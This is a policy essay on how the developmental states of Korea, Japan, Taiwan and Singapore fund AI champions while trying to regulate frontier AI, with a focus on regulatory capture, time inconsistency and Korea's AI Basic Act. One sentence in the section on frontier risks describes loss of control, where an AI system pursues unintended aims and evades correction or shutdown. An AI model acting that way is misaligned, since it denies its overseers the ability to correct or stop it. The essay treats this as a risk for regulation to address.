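# How Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore promote AI and regulate its most dangerous forms

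## Developmental states and frontier AI

Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore grew rich in the second half of the twentieth century under governments that chose industries, found money for them and pushed firms to enter them. These governments worked through capable bureaucracies with close ties to firms, and political scientists call them developmental states. All four now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as one of their chosen industries. They pay for computing capacity, support domestic developers and pursue "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing capacity that a country controls itself. They are also writing rules for AI, and in Korea a single ministry both promotes and regulates it.

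### How the developmental state worked

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson coined the term "developmental state" for Japan. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, Johnson (1982) traced Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975, focusing on the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which funded research and directed investment. Its successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, still makes industrial policy. Johnson granted that other agencies mattered and that the state did not always dominate, but argued that no one can understand the speed and form of Japan's growth without MITI.

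The economist Alice Amsden applied the argument to Korea in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989). She started from the problem that countries industrialising with borrowed technology have low productivity as well as low wages. In the 1960s, cheap labour was not enough for Korean mills to beat Japanese ones, even in cotton spinning. The Korean government therefore deliberately set prices "wrong" to make investments profitable that would have lost money at market prices.

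Credit was the main tool. Park Chung Hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, nationalised the banks, and Korea came to have three levels of interest rates. Amsden's *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990) reports that borrowers on the informal "curb" market paid 15 to 20 percent a year after inflation, while important borrowers at the banks paid about a quarter of that. For more than 25 years, the most favoured firms in targeted industries got foreign loans at rates below inflation.

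The government also closed the home market. For 25 years, no foreign cars appeared on Korean roads and no Korean cars appeared abroad, which suggests the usual problem with protection, that sheltered firms have little reason to improve. To counter this, officials negotiated export targets with firms in virtually every industry. A firm could meet its target only by selling to foreigners who were free to buy elsewhere, so export figures were hard to fake.

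Turkey and India subsidised industry too, but in Amsden's account Korea, Japan and Taiwan differed because the state demanded performance in return and let some firms fail when they did not deliver. In two Korean cases, the owners lost their companies but the factories kept running. Shinjin had a larger share of the Korean car market than Hyundai in the 1960s, but the oil shock and competition from Hyundai's Pony bankrupted it, and the government, as its banker, transferred its holdings to Daewoo. The largest cement producer of the 1970s failed because it tried to perfect an old process instead of switching to a new one, and its plants went to the Ssangyong group.

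The Korean government was less strict with firms than the word "discipline" suggests. An elder of the ruling party owned Ssangyong, and Amsden wrote that the government typically picked close friends to take over troubled firms and had undoubtedly bailed out most of its friends at least once. She argued that these friends still had to perform, above all in exports. She based this on case studies of about 35 enterprises, which she judged by how well they ran their plants, not by their profits.

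Most of this discipline pushed firms to produce and sell more. A safety rule may require a firm to delay or withhold a product, so export targets are a weak precedent for restraining AI developers. Amsden's book describes two closer precedents. At the end of 1986 the Korean government still held down the prices of as many as 110 commodities, from flour to cars and televisions. It also threatened anyone who illegally moved $1 million or more abroad with penalties ranging from ten years in prison to death. Both rules cost money for the national champions, the domestic firms that the state selected or supported to compete abroad. The rule on capital seems to have deterred people in the 1960s and 1970s, though Amsden doubted how many still obeyed it by the 1980s.

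Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) similarly argued that Taiwan's government brought about more investment in certain key industries than markets alone would have produced, while exposing many firms to foreign competition. Taiwan relied on large state enterprises where Korea relied on the chaebol, its family-controlled conglomerates. At the start of industrialisation, these state enterprises accounted for over half of Taiwan's manufacturing value added. Wade's *Lessons from East Asia's Development Experience* (2005) recommended the phrase "governing the market" to Eastern European governments, partly because the term "central planning" had become unacceptable.

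None of this explains why officials who worked so closely with business did not end up working for it. In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) tried to answer that by comparing the computer industries of Korea, Brazil and India in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that a bureaucracy needs both autonomy and close ties to business. Merit recruitment and long careers give it autonomy, because they make officials loyal to the organisation and able to hold a line of their own. The bureaucracy is also embedded, meaning that its officials have dense ties to firms, through which the two sides keep renegotiating goals and policies. Isolated officials would lack information and depend on firms they barely knew to carry out their plans, while well-connected officials without a strong organisation behind them could not rise above the interests of the firms they dealt with. Evans thought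 Korea came close to this ideal and that Brazil and India reached it only in part.

Evans also classified the roles states play in industry. A "custodian" polices firms, and a "demiurge" sets up state companies that compete with them. A "midwife" helps new firms start or draws existing ones into harder kinds of production, and "husbandry" means helping them keep up afterwards. Korea relied on midwifery and husbandry, and by the late 1980s its computer industry was larger and sturdier than those of Brazil and India, which had tied up scarce officials in restrictive rules and state-owned producers. But Evans set out to explain only industrial growth, and a custodian that looks clumsy by that measure may be just what public safety requires. The comparison also cannot show whether Korea's officials, who promoted industry so well, could have policed it well.

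Evans also found, more importantly for AI, that the state lost influence over the firms it had helped build as they succeeded. They began as grateful clients of the state but grew strong enough to attract foreign partners, whose technology and markets made them less dependent on it. Evans says he expected to learn how governments build industries but became intrigued by how doing so can weaken the government's position.

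Amsden left Singapore off her list of late industrialisers because a city-state has no farming economy to transform. She wrote in The American Prospect that the foreign multinational was "a virtual stranger" in Korea. Singapore, by contrast, built its manufacturing on multinationals, which its Economic Development Board courted with tax incentives, industrial land and trained workers. The state is also a major owner of domestic companies, with large stakes in the national airline, the main telecommunications company and the largest bank through its investment company Temasek. Singapore therefore has no private conglomerates on the Korean scale to discipline, but many of the technology companies it might want to restrain are foreign and could move elsewhere.

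### Whether the label still fits

Many economists never accepted the developmental-state account. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) credited the region's governments with getting basics such as low inflation and education right, but concluded that promoting specific industries had generally not worked. Japan's finance ministry, which had pressed for the study and provided $1.2 million for it, saw its own directed credit as a major cause of Japan's success. Wade's *The Developmental State* (2017) favors the developmental explanation for the decades of catching up, but concedes that neither side has decisive evidence because there is nothing like a controlled experiment to draw on. The growth itself is undisputed: Taiwan's economy grew by at least 6 percent a year for 32 consecutive years and Korea's for 29, the longest such runs of any country until China passed both in 2010.

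Korea and Taiwan have also changed since their rapid industrialisation. Korea became a democracy in 1987, and Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Amsden had already wondered whether a democracy could have taken the strong measures used in that period, though the examples of Japan and several European countries suggested to her that it could. By 1996 Korea had also privatised its commercial banks, and after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 it opened its markets further under an International Monetary Fund programme.

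Some scholars argue that Korea, Taiwan and Singapore have become close to neoliberal states, which leave investment mostly to markets. *The Postdevelopmental State*, a study of the Korean economy, cites the spread of insecure work, household debt and the growth of giant groups such as Samsung and Hyundai as signs that the country has left the old model behind. Wade disagrees, arguing that the three states have changed but still steer markets far more than neoliberals would allow. *Adaptive Developmental State in East Asia* similarly argues that the postwar model had to adjust to democracy and open markets.

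Each side is partly right about AI. All four governments still promote chosen industries, as Wade would expect, and are now spending on AI. But they have less leverage over firms than they once did. A Korean ministry today can hardly threaten Samsung with the loss of its bank loans, as Park's officials could. Officials who want to restrain a firm now depend largely on statutes and on the conditions they attach to grants, public contracts and computing capacity.

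### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Which models count as frontier changes from year to year. American companies build most of them, and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals.

Much AI law deals with familiar harms, such as discrimination by a hiring program. Rules for frontier AI address rarer and larger harms, such as those from misuse, loss of control and large accidents. Misuse includes using a model to break into computer networks or to get help making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and evades their efforts to correct it or shut it down. A large accident could result from an ordinary fault in a model that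 helps run a power grid. When thousands of products use the same model, they share its faults.

Many legislators have chosen training compute to define which models their rules cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer's computers perform to train a model. For current language models, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below Korea's threshold of 10²⁶.

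Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet be sure what the model will be able to do. Models trained with more compute have also usually been more capable. And a compute trigger spares small firms, since only a few companies can afford tens of thousands of specialised chips for months.

The amount of compute used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. Training methods improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with far less compute and fall below a threshold that the earlier one crossed. Training compute also excludes the computing a model does after training, when it works at length on a user's problem, which has driven much recent progress. Legislators who set a compute threshold in law have to keep revising it or add a second test.

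A threshold matters only if it has consequences for the developers above it. Some governments impose legal duties and fines, while others rely on soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that no court or agency can enforce with penalties. East Asian officials have long experience with something similar. Japan's MITI was known for "administrative guidance", advice without legal force that firms mostly followed, in part because the ministry also controlled licences and, in the early decades, foreign currency. Whether an AI ministry has similar leverage depends on how much a developer wants its grants and computing capacity.

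Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and research their risks, usually without power to punish. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and Korea each followed in 2024. When a developer grants access to a model, often before its release, an institute's staff try to get it to show dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and check whether its safeguards hold. They report to the developer and their own government, but others decide whether to hold the model back.

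### Four governments and two questions

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the only one of the four frameworks with legal duties specifically for frontier models. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) both enforces the act and promotes the AI industry. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 supports research, development and use, and imposes no fines. Taiwan's AI Basic Act sets out principles and leaves detailed rules to the ministries. Singapore has no general AI law and uses voluntary frameworks and testing tools.

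All four governments face the question of whether a government that funds national champions can credibly restrain them. A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe that the government will still want to keep it later, or will have no choice. The obvious danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Amsden's account of the bankrupt carmaker Shinjin suggests that a government can be hard on a firm it has supported. But Shinjin was already failing when the government abandoned it, and a frontier developer that cuts corners on safety may be the country's most successful company.

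The other question is what these four governments can add to international arrangements for AI safety that the United States and China would not supply without them. All four are middle powers, a term that on AI covers any state, other than those two, with real economic or technical weight but not enough to set world rules alone. Even if Korea or Japan restrained every developer at home, most frontier models would still come from companies that answer first to the US or Chinese government.

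## The case that one government can promote AI and keep it safe

Officials in all four governments describe promoting AI and keeping it safe as parts of the same job. Two days before Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man, MSIT's deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the aim was not to stop AI development but to let people use AI "with a sense of trust". *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the ministry sees the act mainly as a way to help the domestic industry grow, with basic safeguards against the risks of more powerful systems.

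The purpose clause of Korea's AI act, as translated by CSET in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), aims to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. The act's current version, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, has 17 articles on developing the technology and its industry and ten on ethics and trust. One of those ten covers state support for safety certification, so the chapter on ethics and trust also includes some promotion.

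*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, lists "promoting innovation while mitigating risks" as the first of its four principles. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) presented the country's AI law as a balance between development and security. The law provides for a generous AI budget and industry subsidies and sets out seven governance principles, including safety and accountability, according to MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* notes that the law has only 20 clauses.

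In May 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, argued that safety and innovation increasingly reinforce each other. This goes further than the idea of a "balance", which implies that more of one may mean less of the other.

### Safety as a way to win users

In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo argued that Singapore was too small to outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete on trust instead. Singapore wants hospitals, banks and public agencies to build AI deeply into their work, which they will do only if they are confident that the systems are reliable and secure. As she said in July in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue* (2026), "people will not use a technology they do not trust". Safety is therefore part of what Singapore offers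 to companies and researchers choosing where to settle.

Singapore has backed this with some practical work. By May 2026, independent firms had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors in a government-backed programme, according to the government's *NAIS update*, a revision of its national AI strategy. Teo also announced a scheme to accredit private testers, because companies that want their systems tested do not know which testers to trust.

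Japan's and Korea's industrial plans also depend on people using AI. Japan's government has given 180,000 of its employees an AI service called GENAI, and it expects wider use to produce the data and experience that developers need. Korea is preparing "AI for All", a free AI service for the whole population. Officials hope that data from its users will improve Korean models and attract more users, until enough of them are paying that the industry no longer needs state support. Faults that frighten users away would damage both plans.

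A government also has more reason than a single firm to care about public trust in AI. A firm that rushes out an unsafe product keeps the profit if nothing goes wrong, but a scandal would also hurt its competitors. A ministry responsible for the whole industry has to consider the harm to every firm.

But this reasoning works best for harms that users notice. In an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, the head of Korea's AI safety institute, Kim Myung-joo, warned in November 2026 that people who do not use AI can be its victims too. For example, criminals could use a model to attack a hospital that has never been a customer of the developer. The developer's customers have little reason to pay more, or wait longer, to prevent such an attack. To act against these harms, a government has to care about them for their own sake, or fear that a disaster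 would turn the public against AI.

Trust can also rise without AI becoming safer, for example through reassuring publicity. So Singapore's case depends heavily on whether its accredited testers are free to publish bad results or act on them.

### What officials learn by working with developers

Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair of Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, said in September 2026 that nowhere outside the United States and China could compete properly in AI by leaving it to private firms, so the government and firms had to be "one team". As Ahn (2026) reported in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*, Ha wants the state to provide legal, institutional and financial support while firms do the work and invest in research and development. The council's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), Korea's AI action plan, also calls for pooling public and private capacity.

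Ha was explaining how Korea could compete, not how it could prevent accidents. But close cooperation could also help regulators, who often know far less about a product than its developer does. A regulator with no other contact with the developer may learn of a dangerous ability only after the model is released, or after someone has used that ability. Officials who supply a developer's computing capacity can ask what it plans to train, and can examine the model before they supply more.

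MSIT already has this kind of contact through its competition to build Korean foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Experts and users judge the competing models at each stage. During the second stage, a dispute arose over whether teams had tuned their models to the published tests. MSIT asked Artificial Analysis, which ran some of the tests, to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. As organiser of the competition, MSIT could get this check done without opening a legal investigation.

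Officials who are involved early can also ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Japan's Cabinet Office wants developers to design control functions into AI models and evaluators to test the models against technical standards for those functions. A developer can plan such controls more easily before training than after thousands of companies depend on the finished model.

There is also a case for learning before legislating. Singapore's government first tests its assumptions through voluntary frameworks and sector-specific guidance, though it says it will not hesitate to legislate where necessary. Korea has already passed its law, but for at least a year MSIT will not investigate or impose penalties under it, while a support desk helps companies work out whether the rules apply to them. Kim Kyeong-man said the ministry would work through smaller firms' problems with them. If officials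 use the time well, they will enforce better rules later.

Evans's warning about officials with close ties to firms also applies to an AI ministry. It has to be independent enough to ask its developers about safety as well as performance, and prepared to hear that a favoured model is not ready.

### The skills needed for testing

Officials also need people who can understand what developers show them. Teo said that governments without enough technical understanding would be "sunk", because they could not judge for themselves whether they were taking acceptable risks. They might regulate too slowly or ineffectively.

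Japan plans to recruit more technical staff for its AI safety institute and to create a way for ministries to use test results in their rules and guidelines. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (Jung, 2026) describes a visit to Korea's AI safety institute, where staff test the latest Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

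People learn much of the work of checking AI models by building and training them. Engineers who have done so know where a model is likely to fail and how a developer might make a test result look better than it should. A country without an AI industry would have few such engineers to hire and might have to accept foreign companies' accounts of their own products.

Ha also expects governments to restrict exports of the strongest models more often now that systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos have become so good at hacking. In an interview with Choi and Ahn (2026), *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*, he argued that Korea must be able to build competitive models itself in case it loses access to foreign ones. A safety institute that has worked only with foreign models could likewise lose the models its staff practise testing.

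At an October 2026 seminar on whether to slow AI development, Ha called safe frontier AI capability a necessity, not an option. Lee Han-ul of the company AIM Intelligence said there that Korea should be able to assess and control the risks of AI models independently while pursuing international cooperation. *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (Seo, 2026) reports both remarks. Industry speakers at the seminar also argued against slowing down alone.

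Singapore is a counterexample to the claim that only an AI industry can produce good testers. Teo admitted that her country might never control the frontier of AI development, but thought it could still contribute to governance, cybersecurity and real-world testing. Singapore has people with hands-on experience. A public programme builds language models for Southeast Asia, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research Asia have bases there. So the need for testers is a good reason to train engineers and build some models at home, but a weaker reason to pay national champions to catch up with the leading American and Chinese companies.

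### Support as leverage

Testing, however good, restrains a developer only if someone acts on the results. The governments can argue that their spending gives them a stronger tool for this than their laws do. Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,300), and MSIT can impose one only if a company ignores an order to correct a violation.

The support is much larger than the maximum fine. In August 2026 MSIT chose LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage for the third stage of its model competition and promised them graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Renting these chips for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (Ahn, 2026). That is more than 1,300 times the maximum fine.

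Suppose delaying a model for more safety work would cost one of these teams 10 billion won. A fine of 30 million won would not change the team's decision, even if it were certain to pay. The threat of losing computing capacity worth 40 billion won could change it, if the team thought the government had more than a one in four chance of carrying out the threat.

Withdrawing support can also be quicker than punishing a violation. MSIT provides computing capacity in stages, so it can withhold the next stage without first proving that a firm has broken the law. Firms can object, but they are not automatically entitled to it.

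Korean officials already talk about support in this way. The August decision eliminated a fourth team, Motif Technologies, which had done well on international benchmarks but less well on usability. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister at MSIT, said Motif could apply to other government programmes but that special help for it alone would not be appropriate. A month earlier, the MSIT official Lee Jong-geun had said that it would be undesirable to keep supporting a poor AI for All service just because the government had once chosen it, and that officials should consider replacing providers with very few users after a yearly review (Ahn, 2026, *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*).

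Japan can use purchasing in a similar way, and it matters more there because the AI Promotion Act carries no fines. The Cabinet Office says the government can help make AI across Japanese society more trustworthy and transparent by buying it appropriately. A supplier that wants to reach 180,000 public employees has a reason to meet the government's requirements, even if no law makes it do so.

This resembles the older practice that Amsden described in Korea of tying support to performance, with chips and contracts in place of cheap credit. But Ryu and Lee were talking about how well a product works and how many people use it. The same method could restrain a dangerous developer only if safety were also a condition of support. A government that rewards only benchmark scores and user numbers gives the companies it supports a reason to spend less on safety, even if its officials talk about trust.

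The conditions would also have to be as hard to fake as Korea's export targets were. A developer may learn to pass a safety test without making its model safer, which was the issue in the dispute over tuning to benchmarks. Officials would need tests that developers could not prepare for and testers who had no stake in a good result.

Finally, the government would have to be willing to drop a champion that failed. This is easier when other suppliers can take over. Korea still has three teams in its model competition and plans to choose two or three providers for AI for All, while Japan wants GENAI to avoid relying too much on any one company or model. Both governments have other reasons for not relying on a single supplier, but doing so makes each supplier easier to replace. Even so, dropping Motif, which Ryu described as having a small research staff, is much easier than dropping a market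 leader that hospitals and ministries already depend on.

The threat also weakens as the support ends. Ha hopes that the government can eventually "fade out" and leave an AI industry that runs by itself at home and abroad. Korea's most successful developers would then have the least to lose if the ministry stopped supplying their chips.

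## The case that a promoter cannot restrain its own champions

Sceptics doubt that a ministry would ever carry out a threat to stop supplying chips to a careless developer. The officials would be punishing a firm they had chosen, and its failure would count against them. Sceptics argue that even if these officials sincerely want AI to be safe, they will find good reasons to let the country's best developer release a risky model when it is ready, and that the developer knows this from the start.

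### How regulators come to serve an industry

The American economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why regulators side with the firms they oversee. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

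In this theory, a rule that raises prices a little costs each consumer too little to be worth fighting but may be worth a fortune to a few producers. So the producers lobby, pay for campaigns and offer jobs to politicians who leave office, while most consumers never hear of the rule. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small, compact groups find it easier to act together.

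Stigler's examples came from American transport and banking. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler also compared weight limits across the states. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where longer rail journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways. But they were also looser where the roads were better, so concern for the roads may have played a part.

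Stigler overclaimed, according to a ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after his article. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a less absolute view, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. He accepts that some rules improve health or safety on balance, but notes that they can still favour large firms. Small drug companies struggle with the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective, and many small American banks closed under the rules that followed the 2008 crisis. A costly AI safety law could likewise suit LG better than a start-up.

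Stigler assumed that firms have to win officials over. A ministry that promotes an industry needs much less persuading, because its own success depends on the industry's growth. The Korean government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. If MSIT's officials hold back a Korean model, people can see the lost sales but cannot count the accidents prevented.

MSIT has been open about its priorities. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that in September 2025 the ministry promised "minimum necessary regulation" in the detailed rules under Korea's AI Basic Act. The ministry repeated the phrase on the day the act took effect.

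### Why a threat to delay may not be believed

The problem would remain even if officials cared only about the public. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. Unless a law forbids building there, people who understand the government's position will build even if it announces that it will never build dams, because they know it will protect them afterwards.

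Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers in such cases need not be "stupid or evil", since at each moment they do what is best from then on.

The formal version has two periods. People make a decision x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives must take x₁ as given. If it could bind itself beforehand, it would also consider how people's expectations of π₂ affect x₁. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if those expectations do not change x₁, or if changing x₁ does not affect S. For AI, x₁ could be a developer's early safety work and π₂ the government's decision on whether to delay a release.

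Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that launching a model is worth 10 to the state and carries an expected harm of 5. Early safety work costs the developer 2 and cuts the harm to 1. If the developer skips it, the state can force a delay while the developer fixes the model, which also cuts the harm to 1 but costs 6. Because the state is promoting the developer, it counts the developer's costs as its own.

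| What happens | Calculation | Total for the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm does the safety work early | 10 − 2 − 1 | 7 |
| The firm skips it and the state allows the launch | 10 − 5 | 5 |
| The firm skips it and the state forces a delay | 10 − 6 − 1 | 3 |

If the harm falls on other people, only the threat of delay gives the firm a reason to spend 2 on safety. If the firm would bear the full cost of a delay, it will spend the 2 if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in three, and the total is then 7.

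But once the firm has skipped the work, a delay would lose the state 6 and prevent only 4 in harm. The state would therefore choose to launch, which is worth 5 to it, rather than enforce, which is worth 3. The firm can predict this, so it ignores the threat. The state would gain 2 by committing in advance to enforce.

If a separate regulator made the decision and counted only harm to the public, it would compare a harm of 5 with a harm of 1 and order the delay. The firm would expect this and spend 2 to avoid losing 6, so the regulator would not have to delay the launch, and the total would be 7. Even by its own measure, the promoting state does better when it leaves the decision to a regulator that ignores the value of the launch.

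A regulator that counts only harm will also hold up some products that are worth their risks. If the early safety work cost 7 instead of 2, the firm would rather accept the delay, and the total would be 3. A promoting ministry would have allowed the launch, and the total would have been 5.

With the other numbers unchanged, the promoting ministry would also carry out its threat if the expected harm of an unsafe launch were above 7, or if the loss from a delay were below 4. That makes the threat more believable, and the sceptics' argument weaker, when the ministry can see a catastrophe coming or when a sanction would do the country little harm. For example, taking away one team's chips does little harm if MSIT can give them to another good Korean team.

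The first of these exceptions is less reassuring for frontier AI, because nobody knows the odds of a disaster. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a harm of 800, the expected harm is 8 and the ministry would order a delay. If the developer persuades the ministry that the chance is only 1 in 400, the expected harm falls to 2 and the launch goes ahead. A ministry that wants the launch has a motive to believe the lower estimate.

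### Reputation, repeated dealings and elections

The example covers a single launch, but a government deals with the same firms for years and can build a reputation. Enforcing once lowers its payoff from 5 to 3. If later developers then believe the threat, the government gains 2 on each of their launches and recovers its loss on the first. Over an endless series of launches, enforcing is worthwhile as long as the government values each launch at least half as much as the one before.

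This is probably the best answer to the sceptics, and Korea's history gives it some support. But the export targets that Amsden described gave officials many chances to show that they meant what they said, and an AI ministry has far fewer. Korea's model competition is down to three teams, and the minister who bears the loss from delaying a launch may have left office before later launches bring the gain. Officials can also tell themselves that a particular model is a special case.

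Repeated dealings can also make officials more lenient, because officials who will need a developer's cooperation next year have a reason to overlook a fault this year. The constant renegotiation between officials and firms that Evans admired helps them correct plans, but a firm can also use it to negotiate its way out of a safety deadline.

Elections could make a minister more or less likely to delay an unsafe launch. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes a Korean "bashing culture", in which the public and the media condemn the government after a prominent accident if it had no law to punish those responsible. Suppose a minister expects a scandal to reduce the value of an unsafe launch by 3, leaving it worth 2. A delay is worth 3, so the minister orders the delay. But voters also care about jobs and growth, and an accident may happen long after the election.

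### The criticism in Korea

Korean critics say the government promised both promotion and protection, then weakened the protection when it wrote the detailed rules. The most useful account of how this happened is an article on the act by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University. Park thinks a broad law like Korea's tends to overregulate, he has a role on the presidential AI council, and MSIT partly funded his research, so he is not an ally of the activists.

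In Park's account, MSIT put promotion and regulation into one bill to win over groups that wanted different things. Its officials informally implied that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion, and needed the regulation to win support from activist groups and progressive lawmakers. This resembles the flood-plain problem, because the ministry needed those supporters until the bill passed in December 2024 but wrote the rules afterwards.

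Park also thinks that MSIT wanted more power. The part of the ministry that handles AI policy descends from a telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its authority to internet services and digital platforms. A law covering AI in every industry gave MSIT an advantage over rival agencies. This complicates the claim that industry has captured the ministry, since a captured regulator would have little need to seek new powers, but a ministry can want the authority to regulate without wanting to use it against its own champions.

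Civil society groups had complained about the government's priorities before the rules appeared. In April 2025, ahead of the presidential election, 30 groups issued a joint statement, *시민사회, 21대 대통령선거 디지털·AI 시대 민주주의 정책 요구* (2025), which said that most of the candidates' AI policies stressed the benefits of AI and concentrated on promoting the industry. The groups wanted national policy to give proper weight to the risks as well.

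MSIT opened its draft enforcement decree to public comment on 12 November 2025. *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (Lee, 2025) reports three main objections. The first was that the legal category of high-impact AI, which covers AI used in listed sensitive areas such as health care, was too narrow. The act let the government add areas to the list, but the government added none. Critics called the robot dogs that Hyundai Steel had sent to patrol its Dangjin plant a tool for watching workers, but the rules would probably not cover them.

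The second objection was that the draft treated hospitals, employers and banks that use AI as mere "users". A hospital would not have to explain how it used AI in a diagnosis. Critics also objected that MSIT would impose no fines for at least a year. Oh Byung-il, head of the Digital Justice Network, pointed out that the act bans no uses of AI, whereas the European Union bans several. Industry representatives complained that regulation would make Korean AI less competitive.

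The National Human Rights Commission, a state body that advises on rights, gave its opinion on the draft decree on 21 December. The *Korea CSO Joint Statement* (2025), which 15 civil society organisations issued eight days later, sets out the opinion in eight points. The most important point for frontier AI is the threshold at which safety duties apply to the largest models. The commission said that no model in Korea had reached the draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. It also wanted MSIT to delete exceptions to government investigations that the decree had created without a basis in the act. It further called for protection for people affected by AI, such as patients and job applicants, and tighter limits on the exemption for defence and national security.

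The 15 organisations accused MSIT of relaxing the duties of firms and public bodies more than the act allowed. They were also suspicious of an explanatory session that the ministry held on 24 December, two days after the comment period ended. They inferred that it was meant for industry but did not know what anyone said there. The text of the decree is better evidence for their case than this meeting. Most of their complaints concern familiar harms such as unfair hiring and surveillance, so they are weak evidence of how MSIT would treat a dangerous frontier model.

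Some critics outside these groups reached similar conclusions. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, writing about the September draft, said that MSIT had put promotion so far ahead that the act's regulation was "largely symbolic". In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min wrote that, according to the ministry's own documents, the grace period for fines was meant to have the same effect as a moratorium on regulation. The law firm Shin & Kim reported that MSIT continued its promotion in May 2026, proposing further rules under a set of amendments to the act. These included a scheme to identify AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying.

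The critics have also won some arguments, which a strict version of Stigler's theory would not predict. An early bill contained the principle "allow first, regulate later". Activists attacked the principle, the commission recommended dropping it in 2023, and the bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary session. The law that passed in 2024 does not contain the principle. Park credits the groups with significant influence, while the groups say very few of their views were adopted. Both could be right, because the groups had more power over a bill that needed votes than over a decree that MSIT drafted.

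Foreign companies also have influence. Park reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Korean government in 2025 not to require outside certification of AI. He says the government considered such requests carefully because of Korea's alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for American technology. A ministry may therefore be lenient with developers it never chose as champions.

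### The developmental state as an explanation

Some scholars trace these choices to the developmental state. *Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024) links Korea's difficulties with AI law to its long habit of treating information technology as a source of economic growth. On this account, Korean debates present promotion and regulation as a choice between staying competitive and reducing harm, and competitiveness often comes first. That priority would make a ministry lenient even if no firm lobbied it.

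*From Developmental State to Platform State* argues that the Korean government has become something like a platform operator, supplying firms with data, computing capacity and standards. The government also uses regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test products under relaxed rules. The sceptics could add that a government that supplies so much of a product will find it awkward to declare it unsafe.

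9DASHLINE's *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI* finds classic features of the developmental state, such as close coordination between government and industry, in the AI strategies of Japan and Taiwan as well as Korea. It describes sovereign AI as today's version of the earlier drive into heavier and more advanced industries. The likeness does not prove that these governments will be soft on their AI developers, because the older developmental states could be hard on firms that failed to export. But it suggests that they are likely to be strict about developers' commercial performance.

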